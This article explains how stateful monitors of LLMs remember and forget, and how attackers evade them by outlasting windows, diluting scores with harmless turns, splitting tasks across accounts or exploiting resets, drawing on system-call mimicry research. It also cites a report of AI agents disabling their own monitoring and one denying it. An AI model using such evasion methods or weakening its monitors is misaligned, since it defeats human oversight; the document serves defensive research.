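# How Attackers Can Exploit the Memory and Forgetting Rules of Stateful LLM Monitors

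## What does a stateful monitor remember, and how does it forget?

A large language model (LLM) is a program that writes text and, increasingly, operates other software in response to instructions. Companies that offer an LLM usually also run a monitor, often called a guardrail, which is a second system that watches the messages sent to the LLM, its replies or its actions, and raises an alarm or blocks them when something looks harmful. Some monitors judge each message by itself, but a stateful monitor's verdict on the current message also depends on stored information about earlier ones, called its state.

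The idea is older than LLMs. Intrusion detection systems (IDSs) are monitors that look for attacks in the activity of a computer or a network. *A Survey of Intrusion Detection Systems Leveraging Host Data* (Glass-Vanderlan, Iannacone and colleagues, 2018) traces research on them back to a 1972 US Air Force report. An IDS collects data, extracts features from it and passes them to a decision engine. Some engines compare activity with known attack patterns, which produces few false alarms but misses new attacks. Others learn what normal activity looks like and flag departures from it, which can catch new attacks but produces more false alarms. Many IDSs judge sequences of events, so they need a memory too, and researchers have been finding ways around that memory for more than twenty years. We can use their findings to make predictions about LLM monitors.

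A monitor needs memory because some misuse is visible only across many requests. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, a 2025 paper by Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues at Anthropic, describes a monitor for the company's LLM, Claude, when it operates a computer. The paper gives the example of a request to click a button on a web page. The user may be testing a website or running a click farm that defrauds advertisers. Each request is innocent on its own and looks like the last, so a monitor that scores every request alone gives the thousandth click the same score as the first. Changing the monitor's alarm level does not help, because a level low enough to stop the click farm also stops every tester.

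Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026), in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, define the problem formally by three conditions: the conversation as a whole violates a policy, no single turn reaches the alarm level of a monitor that scores turns alone, and some scoring function that also uses the earlier turns reaches its own alarm level. The last condition excludes harm that no amount of memory would reveal.

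How much memory helps a monitor depends on the test. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) ran monitors over transcripts in which a user splits a harmful task into innocuous-looking requests to an AI agent (an LLM that acts through software tools). A monitor that saw only the agent's current message caught 78% of the harmful transcripts, and one that saw the whole conversation caught 96%, with both allowed to flag at most 10% of the harmless ones. The memoryless monitor may have done this well because every harmful transcript in the benchmark contains a point at which the agent commits to the harmful goal.

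### Kinds of memory

Each kind of memory comes with a forgetting rule, the rule by which stored evidence drops out, fades or gives way to something else.

The simplest memory is a fixed window over the last few events. In *FinHarness*, Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a safety layer for agents that handle financial transactions. It adds up the risk scores of the last five steps, and when the sum passes 1.0, a stronger LLM judges the case. In their example, every step of an attack scores 0.22, which is too low to raise an alarm on its own. Four steps add up to 0.88, and the fifth brings the sum to 1.10. A sixth step would push the first out of the window, however important the first was, because the window drops steps by age alone. In *DeepContext*, Albrethsen, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue that an attacker can defeat any such window by spreading the attack over a longer span than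 the window covers. This follows from the definition of a window, though they give no experiment for it.

A count of recent alarms keeps even less. The older detector pH counted unfamiliar sequences of system calls, the requests a program makes to its operating system. OpenAI's *Safety checks*, the company's guidance for developers, describes a similar system today. An organisation whose requests repeatedly reach a high risk level receives errors and a warning email, and loses access to the model if the requests continue past a time limit, usually seven days. This kind of count leaves out events that score just under the alarm level, and drops old alarms once the counting period has passed.

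With a fading score, old evidence loses weight gradually instead of dropping out all at once, as it does with a window. FinHarness uses both. At each user turn, the session's score becomes either the risk of the new turn or 0.7 times the old score, whichever is larger, so a quiet turn lowers the score by 30%. Jia and colleagues chose this rate so that one isolated weak signal would drop out of the warnings after a single quiet turn. Three kinds of warning sign, including an appeal to a nonexistent approval code, stop the score from fading for the rest of the session. Repeated weak signals cannot build up in this score, because the rule takes the larger of two numbers instead of adding them, so FinHarness relies on the window to accumulate them.

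A recurrent neural network's memory is a hidden state, a list of numbers. After each message, the network recomputes the list from its old values and the new message. DeepContext, a guardrail of this type, uses learned forgetting, which means its forgetting rule comes from training on example conversations rather than from an engineer. Training sets parameters called gates, which determine from the content of the current message how much of each stored number survives. Old evidence loses its effect when later messages overwrite it, so the attacker, who writes some of those messages, has at least some influence over what the network discards.

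Some monitors keep a written summary. In the Anthropic system, an LLM condenses each interaction, which can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens (word fragments), into a few hundred. A second pass summarises hundreds of these summaries together, usually all from one user, which makes a click farm visible. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes short factual notes that carry safety-relevant context from one conversation into later ones for a limited time, at present only for suicide, self-harm and harm to others. The monitor loses evidence when the summariser leaves it out or when the note expires. Omission seems uncommon, since Sumers and colleagues report that human reviewers found 98% of the interaction summaries complete enough for judging harm, and 96% accurate enough. They give no separate figure for users who try to keep something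 out of the summary, which is the most important case here.

A monitor that stores past transcripts keeps the evidence itself and looks it up when needed. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which an ordinary monitor first gives each request a suspicion score. The system then clusters the request with similar ones from all accounts. If the request looks suspicious, or its cluster has gathered enough suspicious material, an LLM judge reads the request together with the top-ranked earlier entries. Old evidence can therefore remain in the store but have no effect, because it landed in another cluster or ranked too low to reach the judge. Testers found that related parts of one attack could end up in neighbouring clusters, which delayed review. They also found that ambiguous examples stayed in memory too long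 and caused false alarms, which is a good reason for a monitor to discard some of what it stores.

The last option is to reread the whole transcript at every turn. *Defensive M2S* (2026) treats this as the conventional design but objects to the computation it requires, which grows with every message. It proposes keeping the user's messages and dropping the assistant's replies instead. Albrethsen and colleagues call the rereading design stateless because the model carries nothing over between readings. The design counts as stateful here because the verdict depends on a stored record. The monitor deletes nothing from that record, but evidence in it can still lose its effect. In tests with Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1, *Classifier context rot* found that the models missed dangerous actions 2 to 30 times more often when 800,000 tokens of harmless activity came first.

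### Three weaknesses

Most of these forgetting rules fail in one or more of three ways, and the rest of the discussion follows them.

Evidence fades when it loses weight just because turns or time pass. Windows, alarm counts, decaying scores and expiring notes all make evidence fade by design. The danger this poses for LLM monitors is so far mostly a prediction from how the rules work.

Evidence is outweighed when it is still present but the harmless material around it decides the verdict. *Peak + Accumulation* (Corll, 2026) first proves that an average score does not reflect persistence. If every turn of a conversation scores 0.5, the average is 0.5 after both four turns and twenty, so a monitor with its alarm level at 0.7 never reacts. Corll's replacement takes the highest single score and adds, among other things, a bonus for the share of turns that look suspicious. It missed 54 of 588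 attacks, and in 15 of those, harmless opening turns pulled the share down. The attack conversations were synthetic, with sentences from a public collection of adversarial prompts, so the count shows that dilution happens but is weak evidence of how often real attackers would achieve it.

The third weakness is the reset, after which the monitor starts again without its earlier evidence. A restart, a timeout, a new session or a new account can cause one. Developers who build on OpenAI's models can label each user with a safety identifier, which lets OpenAI block one person without blocking the whole application. These identifiers do not carry over between sessions or APIs, so the developer has to send the same one again each time. OpenAI also asks developers to prevent blocked users from opening new accounts. This documentation shows that the gap exists, but it does not measure an attack that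 exploits it.

### Who the attacker is, and what the attacker knows

The most obvious attacker is a user, who can choose the order, wording and pace of the requests. An outsider can also attack by planting instructions in an email or web page that the agent reads, which is known as prompt injection. A monitor can miss these injections even when it remembers the full conversation. When Pramod and colleagues gave a monitor the full conversation and asked it to judge the intent of the requests, it separated injected transcripts from harmless ones about as well as chance. When they asked the same model to judge the agent's actions instead, using the same history, it separated them almost perfectly.

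An attack spread across a group of accounts is harder to deal with, because each account does one harmless-looking piece of the work and a memory tied to a single conversation or user never holds more than that piece. Brown and colleagues cite a real campaign against thirty targets, reported by Anthropic in 2025, in which the attackers split their operation into small, innocent-seeming tasks. Anthropic recognised the misuse by combining evidence from separate sessions. In Brown and colleagues' own tests, a standard monitor caught an attack of this type only a fifth as often as it caught earlier agent attacks.

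The attacker may also be the monitored agent. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), OpenAI disclosed that agents had weakened its internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks, and that one of them later denied it. Weakening a monitor is cruder than outlasting its memory, but it is enough to make the agent a possible attacker. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes the layers of monitoring the company now uses on its own agents, from probes of a model's internal activity to automated investigation and a human response.

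Security work normally assumes that the attacker knows how the defence operates. In *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems*, Wagner and Soto (2002) gave the practical reason that once many sites run a detector, its source code will be very hard to keep secret. An attacker could also approximate the detector's private record of normal behaviour by studying similar machines. Secrecy is somewhat easier for LLM monitors because they run on a company's own servers. Anthropic, for example, does not publish the exact prompt of its summariser. But a user can still try different inputs and observe what the monitor blocks, so it would be unwise for the defence to rely on secrecy.

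An adaptive attacker knows the defence and changes the attack in response. Results on a fixed set of test conversations are weak evidence of how a monitor would perform against such an attacker, a limitation Pramod and colleagues acknowledge in their own benchmark. Brown's team went further and gave full access to the monitor for two months to six testers, who produced more than 100,000 attacks. That exercise revealed the clustering failures described above.

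### Measuring a monitor

Most monitors produce a score and raise an alarm when it reaches a chosen threshold. Recall is the share of attacks the monitor catches. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases it wrongly flags. Time to detection is the number of turns or actions the attacker completes before the alarm. The numbers below are invented and describe one monitor tested on 100 attacks and 1,000 harmless conversations.

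| Threshold | Attacks caught | Recall | Harmless conversations flagged | False positive rate | Average time to detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 95 | 95% | 80 | 8% | 3 turns |
| 0.6 | 85 | 85% | 20 | 2% | 5 turns |
| 0.8 | 60 | 60% | 4 | 0.4% | 9 turns |

Lowering the threshold improves recall and speed but flags more harmless users, so a recall figure means little without the false positive rate. Because attacks are rare, even a low false positive rate can produce far more false alarms than real ones. On a service with 100,000 harmless conversations and ten attacks a day, the rates in the middle row would result in about 2,000 false alarms and eight or nine real ones.

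A fair test of whether memory helps compares monitors at the same false positive rate. Brown and colleagues did this with a hundred times as much harmless traffic as attack traffic. At a false positive rate of 1.47%, their monitor with memory caught 65.8% of attack campaigns, while the best monitor without memory caught 55%. The gain is real but moderate, and it shrinks as the harmless traffic grows.

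Measuring time to detection requires a rule for attacks the monitor misses. Brown's team uses the full length of the attack as the detection time, so a monitor can't appear fast by catching only the easy cases. An alarm can also come too early. Pramod and colleagues count a detection as successful only if the first alarm falls between the agent's first harmful commitment and the completion of the goal. The monitor that read the whole conversation usually raised the alarm before then, so it succeeded on just 17% of the split-up tasks, against 33% for the monitor that read only the current message. Much of this shortfall is due to the scoring rule, because most of the early alarms came on the user's message immediately before the agent's first harmful commitment, when many operators would be glad to have the warning.

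## How did attackers get past detectors that watched system calls?

A program has to make a system call to the operating system to open a file, send data over a network or start another program. Unix systems in the 1990s offered about 200 kinds of call. An attacker who takes over a program nearly always needs system calls too, because code that makes none can do little harm outside that program. The trace, the ordered record of a program's calls, is therefore useful for an IDS to watch.

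The programs most worth watching are those with an administrator's powers, such as mail servers. Hofmeyr, Forrest and Somayaji (1998) point out in *Intrusion Detection using Sequences of System Calls* that such a program does a limited job in much the same way every day, whereas users do many different things and change their habits. A detector can therefore learn a mail server's normal behavior more easily than a person's.

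### Learning what is normal

*A Sense of Self for Unix Processes* (Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues, 1996) introduced the detection method that most later attackers studied. During training, the detector slides a short window along system-call traces from normal use and stores the patterns it finds. During monitoring, it slides the same window along new traces and counts mismatches, which are patterns missing from the store.

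Suppose a program keeps repeating the events open, read, read, send, and the detector's window holds two events. During training, the detector stores four pairs: open-read, read-read, read-send and send-open. If send directly follows open in a later trace, the detector counts a mismatch because that pair never occurred in training.

The original version of the method, by Forrest and colleagues, stored pairs of calls and the distance between them, using windows of 5, 6 and 11 calls. Hofmeyr and colleagues later switched to exact runs of ten calls, which is stricter. Descriptions of the method usually say instead that it stores every run of six calls seen in normal use, and Wagner and Soto modelled it that way.

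A detector that stores pairs of calls accepts more sequences than one that stores exact runs. Suppose that in normal use the call C has followed A, B and has also followed D, E. A detector that stores exact runs accepts C only after those two combinations. A detector that stores pairs separately records which calls have appeared at each position before C, so it also accepts C after A, E or after D, B. Inoue and Somayaji (2007), in *Lookahead Pairs and Full Sequences*, measured the difference on named, a program that looks up internet addresses. With a window of six, its training traces contained 958 distinct runs, while the pairs drawn from the same traces allowed about 9.4 million.

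Forrest and colleagues trained their detector on the mail server sendmail with 112 test messages, which produced more than 1.5 million calls. About 1,500 pairs of calls covered all this activity, which was much more regular than they had expected. They then ran three successful attacks on sendmail and one on a printing program. With a window of six, the attacks produced mismatches in 0.3% to 4.2% of comparisons. But a harmless fault that made two mailboxes forward messages to each other endlessly produced 1.8%, six times the rate of the least visible attack. A mismatch rate is therefore evidence of unusual behaviour, but an operator still has to work out whether an attack caused it.

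They acknowledged that the method ignores timing and the arguments of a call, such as which file the program opens. It would almost certainly miss an attack that leads the program to make its usual calls, and would probably miss an intruder who logs in with someone else's password.

### Slowing the program down

In *Automated Response Using System-Call Delays*, Somayaji and Forrest (2000) built the method into Linux as a detector called pH, short for process homeostasis. They thought false alarms were unavoidable because programs and the ways people use them keep changing. So they wanted an automatic response that would do little damage after a false alarm, and chose to slow the suspicious program down.

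pH compares each call with the five before it and marks the call as anomalous if any of the pairs is new. It keeps these marks for the last 128 calls. If n of them are anomalous, pH delays every further call by 2 to the power n time units. With a unit of a hundredth of a second, two anomalies cost 0.04 seconds per call, which nobody would notice. Ten cost about ten seconds, and twenty cost nearly three hours. Long before that, network connections time out and the program effectively stops.

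pH therefore has a short memory for patterns and a longer one for anomalies. The longer one fades by calls and not by the clock, so an attacker who has caused some anomalies can't simply wait for pH to forget them. The hijacked program has to make up to 128 more calls, each of them slowed.

Somayaji and Forrest also anticipated that a hijacked process might look normal again after switching to a different program, because pH then loads the new program's stored profile. pH therefore records the highest anomaly count the process has ever reached, and if that count exceeds a set limit, pH blocks the process from starting another program. They tested pH on a hidden backdoor, a break-in that overran a program's memory, and an attack that used a flaw in Linux itself. The delays alone hindered all three attacks, and blocking new programs stopped them.

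Another rule in pH looks riskier, because a patient attacker might be able to use it to train the detector. Once a program's total number of anomalies passes a limit, pH accepts the new behaviour as normal, so that administrators don't have to approve every harmless change. Somayaji and Forrest recommend a limit of at least 20 on a settled system, to keep pH from learning the behaviour of attacks. Wagner and Soto's attack did not need this rule.

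### Six ideas for evasion

Wagner and Soto began with an attacker who has already taken control of a program and wants to carry out a particular harmful sequence of calls. They listed six ways to avoid an alarm, from the simplest to the most powerful:

1. Cause harm without making any system calls. A hijacked mail program could, for example, reverse the meaning of some of the chief executive's emails. The detector has nothing to examine, but the attacker can do little to the rest of the computer this way.
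2. Wait until the detector would accept the harmful sequence, and insert it then. The moment may never come, and the program may look abnormal when it resumes its own work.
3. Create the right moment. The attacker abandons the real program, issues calls that the detector would accept from it, and inserts the harmful ones where they fit. Wagner and Soto named this a mimicry attack.
4. Keep the normal calls but change their arguments. If the detector records only the names of calls, opening the password file looks the same as opening any other file.
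5. Pad the sequence with semantic no-ops, which are calls that appear in the trace but make no difference to the attacker's goal. An example is reading zero bytes from a file.
6. Replace the sequence with an equivalent one. The attacker can often reorder calls, merge repeated ones or swap one call for another with the same effect. It may also be possible to split the work between two copies of the program, which most detectors monitored separately.

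An attacker can combine these ideas. Padding defeats a detector with a short memory by spreading the harmful calls apart. When the second one arrives, the first has already dropped out of the window, so the detector compares the second only with harmless neighbours.

Wagner and Soto found that almost every system call can serve as a no-op, with a few exceptions such as the call that ends the program. Attackers need this variety because a few kinds of no-op might not fit between the harmful calls. A call with an invalid argument fails and changes nothing, yet every detector Wagner and Soto knew of recorded it exactly like a successful one. They suggested that designers record failures and arguments too.

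### When a hidden version exists

Wagner and Soto turned these ideas into a test that a computer can run. For a given detector, let A be the set of all traces that it accepts without an alarm. For a given attack, let M be the set of all traces that achieve the attacker's goal, including the padded and rearranged versions. A mimicry attack is possible exactly when the two sets have at least one trace in common:

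A ∩ M ≠ ∅

If the attack needs the calls m₁, m₂, …, mₙ in that order, and N is the set of calls that can serve as no-ops, then M contains every trace of the form

N\* m₁ N\* m₂ N\* … N\* mₙ N\*

where N\* stands for any number of no-ops, including none.

The condition is close to a definition, but it is useful because the detector's memory is finite. Both sets can contain infinitely many traces, since an attacker can always add more padding, so nobody could check them one by one. But a detector that checks runs of six calls only has to store the last five to classify the next. It is a finite automaton, which means it can be in only a limited number of states however long the trace becomes, and a computer can search through all of them.

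The invented program from earlier shows how the search works. Its detector has a window of two, so the detector's state is the last event. This time, the program can also perform a fourth event, delete, which it never did in training.

| Last event | Accepted next | Alarm if next |
|---|---|---|
| open | read | open, send, delete |
| read | read, send | open, delete |
| send | open | read, send, delete |

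Suppose the attacker wants to open a private file and send it, and can use read as a no-op. The search tracks the last event and how many of the attacker's two steps are complete. There are three possible last events and three stages of progress, so it has only nine combinations to examine.

The attacker takes control just after a send, with no steps of the attack complete. The table allows only open next, which completes the first step. Sending now would raise an alarm, but the table allows read, which changes the last event without undoing any progress. The table then allows send, which completes the attack. The search has found the hidden trace open, read, send.

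Now suppose the attacker wants to open a file and delete it. After open, the detector accepts only read. After read, the attacker can add more reads, but delete always raises an alarm. The search runs out of new combinations and stops, which proves that no version of this attack with read as padding can get past the detector. The proof covers only the versions included in M, and an attacker may think of others.

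A longer window makes the first attack a little harder. With a window of three calls, the sequence open-read-send is new, so the detector catches the hidden trace. The attacker can then add a second read. This produces open, read, read, send, which is identical to the program's normal trace, so no window length would flag it. The only difference is which file the program sends, and the detector doesn't record that. Inoue and Somayaji made the same point about real detectors in their 2007 comparison: longer windows limit the attacker's choices, but an attack that copies a complete normal trace passes at any length.

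The search also took less than a second at a realistic scale. In tests by Wagner and Soto, the detector's automaton typically had a few thousand states and the attack's had about six, which gave tens of thousands of combinations to search. They showed that the same construction also works against detectors that tolerate occasional mismatches, such as one that raises an alarm only when at least 6 of the last 20 runs are new.

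### The experiment on an FTP server

Wagner and Soto tried the method on pH, the only detector whose source code they could obtain. They attacked wuftpd, a server for transferring files over FTP. They first trained pH by running the server on hundreds of large downloads over two days. Then they picked a published exploit more or less at random and confirmed that pH detected it in its original form.

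The exploit's payload, the part that runs once the attacker has control, made 15 system calls to break out of the restricted area of the file system and open a command shell with full privileges. Wagner and Soto replaced nine repeated calls with a single equivalent one. They then searched for a version that would escape detection, allowing any amount of padding, but found none.

Like delete in the invented example, three of the payload's calls could not occur in any trace that the detector accepted, so no padding could hide them. But the attacker could do without all three. One created a directory, and an existing directory would work just as well. The other two were there to open the command shell. An attacker who decides in advance what to do doesn't need a shell, so Wagner and Soto had the payload add a new administrator account to the password file instead.

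The changed attack needed eight calls. This time the search found a version hidden from pH, a trace of about 135 calls in which all but those eight were padding. A check with stide, a separate program that is stricter than pH because it stores exact runs of calls, found zero mismatches. Finding the trace took a few hours with the software already written.

The attack produced no mismatches, even though pH would have tolerated a few. pH's longer memory didn't help, because its count over 128 calls includes only anomalies that the six-call window has already flagged, and the window flagged none. An LLM monitor that counts alarms from single messages should have the same weakness.

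The training data probably made the attacker's task harder than usual. A server that only handles large downloads has a narrow range of behaviour, and the attacker has to build the padding from it. A detector trained on everything the server can do would accept more traces.

The experiment provides only limited evidence. Wagner and Soto never turned the trace into a working exploit or ran it against a machine protected by pH. They changed what the original attack did, although the new version was about as harmful. They tested one exploit, one server, one operating system in its default configuration and one detector. They did not measure how well an attacker could predict the normal patterns on someone else's machine, or how many vulnerabilities give an attacker enough control to run such a long sequence. They concluded that they had shown that a risk existed but had too little data to judge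 its size.

They also assumed that the attacker could take control of the program without leaving a mark in the trace. They argued that this is true of many break-ins, because overrunning a program's memory does not in itself require a system call. But preparing a break-in can make the program make unusual system calls before the attacker can choose them. In attacks on four Linux programs, including a later version of the same FTP server, this opening phase would have produced mismatch rates of 3% to 25% even if every later call had looked normal. On the FTP server, it accounted for nearly three quarters of the original attack's mismatches.

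An attacker can dilute such a percentage, like an average score, by adding harmless calls after the break-in. pH's count is harder to dilute because the anomalies from the break-in stay among the last 128 calls. If there are enough of them, the delays may freeze the program before the payload can run. So the break-in can expose an attack even when the payload is perfectly hidden. This helps LLM monitors less, because someone who misuses an LLM directly doesn't have to break in first and can choose every message from the beginning.

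### Other attacks on the same detectors

Tan, Killourhy and Maxion (2002) reached a similar result independently and slightly earlier in *Undermining an Anomaly-Based Intrusion Detection System Using Common Exploits*, working from the length of the window. A detector that stores exact runs detects an attack only if the trace contains a new run that fits inside the window. Li and Das (2018) state this condition formally in *Analyzing and Improving Performance of a Class of Anomaly-based Intrusion Detectors*. In the invented example, the shortest new run in the trace open, read, send is three events long, so the detector needs a window of at least three events to catch it.

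Tan and colleagues altered attacks on two Linux programs, traceroute and passwd, until the shortest run of system calls that stide had not seen in training was longer than its window. *What Happened to Anomaly Detection?* (Inoue and Somayaji, 2006) counts this work among the first implementations of mimicry, whereas nobody built the FTP server trace into an exploit. The two teams used different methods and found the same weakness within a year, so it was probably not peculiar to that server.

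Designers responded by recording more about each call. Some detectors checked which instruction made the call, and others also checked the chain of functions that led to it. These checks stop an attacker's code from making calls directly. The attacker can still jump to a place where the program itself makes the call, but control then returns to the program. Many people concluded that an attacker could make at most one undetected call, and most attacks need several.

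*Automating Mimicry Attacks Using Static Binary Analysis* (Kruegel, Kirda and colleagues, 2005) showed that this conclusion was wrong. Before giving up control, the attacker can alter the program's memory so that the program later returns control to the attacker. If the attacker repeats this for each call, only the order of the calls matters, as in ordinary mimicry. Kruegel and colleagues built a tool that analyses a program and finds the necessary changes automatically. They used it to exploit three vulnerable sample programs without triggering the detectors, and ran the analysis on three real applications to see whether the technique applied more widely.

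### How much does mimicry matter?

By 2006, much of the research on these detectors focused on resisting mimicry. Inoue and Somayaji thought this was a mistake. They accepted that mimicry worked, but argued that keeping false alarms low and catching a wide range of attacks mattered at least as much, and that designers were sacrificing both to make mimicry harder. Somayaji had helped design pH, so he was partly defending his own approach, but evidence supports their argument.

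They first argue that many attacks can't use mimicry, because an attacker must control the program's calls to disguise them. In the original experiments by Forrest's group, only one of the successful attacks injected code that would have given the attacker this control. The others tricked the program into misusing its own features, for example by getting the mail server to write a message over a file the attacker had chosen. In those cases the program's existing code determined the calls, and the detector could notice that the program was behaving unusually. But this is only a handful of attacks from the 1990s, too few to show how common mimicry could become.

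They also argued that some of the proposed fixes made detectors worse. One was to derive the accepted behaviour from the program's code instead of learning it from use. Such a detector raises almost no false alarms because it accepts everything the code permits, so it also misses attacks that use a rare path through the code. pH, which learned from use, had caught a backdoor in a remote login program even though the backdoor was already there during training. Nobody had used it in that period, so its calls were still new when somebody did.

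The clearest drawback of a longer memory is more false alarms. In their 2007 comparison, Inoue and Somayaji trained detectors on 21 days of traces from the DNS server `named` and tested them on 12 more days of normal use.

| Window length | False alarms per day, pairs | False alarms per day, exact runs |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.26 | 9 |
| 10 | 0.94 | 34 |
| 20 | 3.9 | 307 |
| 32 | 7.1 | 1,534 |

With exact runs, lengthening the window from 6 to 32 system calls raised false alarms from nine a day to more than one a minute. Pairs kept the number manageable by accepting millions of sequences that the server had never produced, any of which an attacker could try to use. Inoue and Somayaji therefore expected pairs to be easier to mimic, but they did not test this with an attack. They also doubted that windows longer than ten were practical on working systems, even with pairs.

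## Did richer models of program behaviour stop mimicry?

Longer windows caused too many false alarms, so designers who wanted to make mimicry harder mostly gave their detectors more information about each event. In Wagner and Soto's notation, extra information shrinks A, the set of traces a detector accepts. The extra information stops an attack only if A no longer contains any version of it.

### Arguments and program position

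In 2006, Mutz, Valeur and colleagues, in *Anomalous System Call Detection*, described a detector that reads the arguments of system calls. For each kind of call a program makes, it learns what normal arguments look like, using several small models. One of them learns the mean length μ and the variance σ² of text arguments such as file names. An argument of length l, longer than the mean, gets the score

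p(l) = σ² / (l − μ)²

which is an upper limit on how probable such a length is. If file names average 20 characters with a variance of 25, a name of 30 characters scores 0.25 and a name of 300 characters scores about 0.0003. Attacks that hide code in a file name can need hundreds of characters, and padding the name only lowers its score further. Another model checks whether the mix of characters is normal.

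The detector checks each call separately, regardless of order, so harmless calls before or after an abnormal argument do not hide it. But the attacker can arrange the calls in any order, and Mutz and colleagues acknowledge that the detector misses attacks whose arguments look normal. The name of the password file is short and made of ordinary characters, so neither of these models would flag it.

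Gao, Reiter and Song (2004), in *On Gray-Box Program Tracking for Anomaly Detection*, studied where in the program each system call comes from, leaving aside the call's arguments. Their simplest detectors recorded only the call's name. Others also recorded the place in the program that made the call, and the most detailed ones added the return addresses, which show the chain of functions that led there. The researchers also varied how many earlier events the detectors remembered.

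Return addresses help a detector when different parts of a program share code. For example, a login function and a download function might use the same helper to open files. After a login the program reads the file, and after a download request it sends the file. A detector that records only the position inside the helper stores the same event in both cases, so it accepts a login's open followed by a download's send, which the real program can never do. Return addresses identify which function called the helper, so a detector that records them can reject this sequence.

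Gao and colleagues trained their detectors on four to nine million calls from each of four web and file servers. They searched for the shortest undetected trace that would add an administrator account. On one version of the Apache web server, a detector that read return addresses and remembered one event still missed a trace of 28 calls. When it remembered two events, no undetected trace existed. A detector that remembered two events but did not read return addresses still allowed the attack. So a very short memory can be enough if each remembered event is specific, at least for this attack on this server.

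But attackers can forge return addresses. Gao and colleagues did so on a small demonstration program and evaded several detectors, including one built by the inventors of return-address checking. The attacker has to send the false addresses along with the attack, and the flaw that lets the attacker in may not leave enough room for them. For one FTP server, they took up a few kilobytes in some configurations. Checking the addresses slowed a large test job by just under 6%. Gao and colleagues assumed that the training data covered all normal behaviour, so they did not measure false alarms.

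### A recurrent network that reads branches

A program takes many branches, or jumps from one instruction to another, between two system calls. Modern processors can log them with little overhead. *Mimicry Resilient Program Behavior Modeling with LSTM based Branch Models* (Yi, Kim and colleagues, 2018) compared the branches of a normal open call with those of a no-op version with an invalid argument. The first 22 branches were identical. The normal call then took several hundred more to open the file, while the no-op took about 160 to handle the error.

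A detector that tracks branches can therefore spot padding made of calls that fail. A harmless call that succeeds would produce normal branches inside the operating system, so the detector would have to notice something odd in the attacker's surrounding code.

A program has far too many possible branches for a monitor to store every normal sequence of them. Yi and colleagues therefore trained an LSTM, a recurrent neural network that learns what to forget, to predict each branch from the earlier ones. The less probable a sequence's branches are on average, the higher its suspicion score. They trained the network on normal activity from three server programs and tested it on four published attacks. Nearly all the attack sequences had high scores, but so did a few normal ones that contained rare events, such as the crash of a computer that one of the programs was monitoring.

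Yi and colleagues accepted that mimicry was still possible in theory, but expected it to be "considerably difficult" in practice because an attacker would struggle to find branches that do nothing. That is plausible, but they called their findings preliminary and did not test a mimicry attack against the model. Mimicry may be easier than they expected, because the score is an average that a long run of predictable branches might dilute, and because the attacker's own events influence what the network forgets.

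### UNICORN's fading memory

An intruder in a company's network may stay for weeks and spread the attack over many programs. A detector that watches one program at a time will probably miss the links between them. A provenance graph records these links. Its nodes are processes, files and network connections, and its edges are the events between them. If a browser saves a file, and days later that file runs as a program and contacts an unknown server, the graph joins all these events into one chain.

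*UNICORN* (Han, Pasquier and colleagues, 2020) describes a detector that summarises the graph of a whole machine. For each node, the detector records the pattern of events that led there, going back up to three steps. It counts how often each pattern occurs and compresses the counts into a fixed-size summary. It makes a new summary every few thousand events and compares the summaries and their order with those from normal operation. The model of normal behaviour doesn't change after training, so a patient intruder can't retrain it, as they could with pH.

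UNICORN's forgetting rule is exponential decay. An observation of age Δt adds less than one to its pattern's count. Its weight is

w = e^(−λΔt)

where λ sets the speed of forgetting. Han and colleagues found that λ = 0 (never forgetting) and λ = 1 (forgetting almost at once) both gave poor results, and that about 0.02 worked well. At that setting, an observation loses half its weight after about 35 units of time.

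As with pH, old evidence fades as new events occur, not as clock time passes, so an intruder gains nothing by waiting on an idle machine. On a busy machine, other programs supply those events, and an intruder could presumably speed up the fading by producing harmless ones. Han and colleagues did not test that, but they anticipated that intruders would try to outlast the memory, so they let an old event keep its full weight if it is causally connected to current activity. If an intruder uses a file planted last week, the planting counts again. Since the patterns go back only three steps, the exemption presumably doesn't reach much further.

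The wider context clearly helped. On recordings of ordinary browsing, UNICORN wrongly flagged 96 of 125 harmless graphs when its patterns went back one step, but only 2 when they went back three. Han and colleagues also tested it on data from exercises run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, in which a professional team attacked computers while they did ordinary work. UNICORN caught every attack in three of these datasets with almost no false alarms, although the attacks made up less than 0.001% of the recorded data. In two attacks that the researchers staged themselves, recall was 96% and 80%. These attacks were harder to detect because the attacker already knew the target and did not need to explore it.

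Han and colleagues expected mimicry to be harder against UNICORN than against detectors that analyse system-call sequences. A graph's complicated structure is difficult to imitate without disturbing the attack, and UNICORN also adds some randomness to its summaries.

### Diluting a whole graph

Three years later, Goyal, Han and colleagues showed otherwise in *Sometimes, You Aren't What You Do* (2023). They tested mimicry against UNICORN and four other graph detectors: StreamSpot, ProvDetector, Pagoda and a neural network they built themselves. The simulated attacker could add harmless activity but had to leave the original attack intact. The tests used 100 recordings of one browser attack and, for three of the detectors, a more realistic attack from the DARPA exercises. Every attack padded with enough harmless activity escaped detection.

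Adding about 40,000 events hid all the browser attacks from UNICORN. That was more than the attacks' average of 28,000 events, but only 14% of an average harmless recording. In the DARPA data, hiding the attacks took 80,000 added events, or 1.6% of normal activity. Counting events would not have revealed the padding in either case.

Padding works because UNICORN has to compare graphs of different sizes, so it looks at each pattern's share of the total. If an attack produces m patterns and everything else produces b, the attack's share is

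m / (m + b)

Suppose 100 of 1,000 patterns, or 10%, come from the attack. If the attacker adds 9,000 harmless patterns in normal proportions, that share falls to 1%. The summary still contains all 100 suspicious patterns, but as a whole it now looks normal. The attack doesn't depend on UNICORN's forgetting rule.

UNICORN's input graph contains the full history, including the fact that the intruder started this extra activity, which ought to make the activity suspicious. But when UNICORN summarises the graph, its patterns go back only three steps, so it can't distinguish the intruder's harmless activity from anyone else's beyond that distance from the break-in.

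ProvDetector avoids this kind of dilution by examining only the 20 rarest chains of events. But evading it took even fewer events, 9,000 to 10,000, because rare but harmless chains could push the attack out of the top 20. Goyal and colleagues expect this number to stay the same even if the graph covers months or years. An LLM monitor that passes only its top-ranked records to a judge could have the same weakness.

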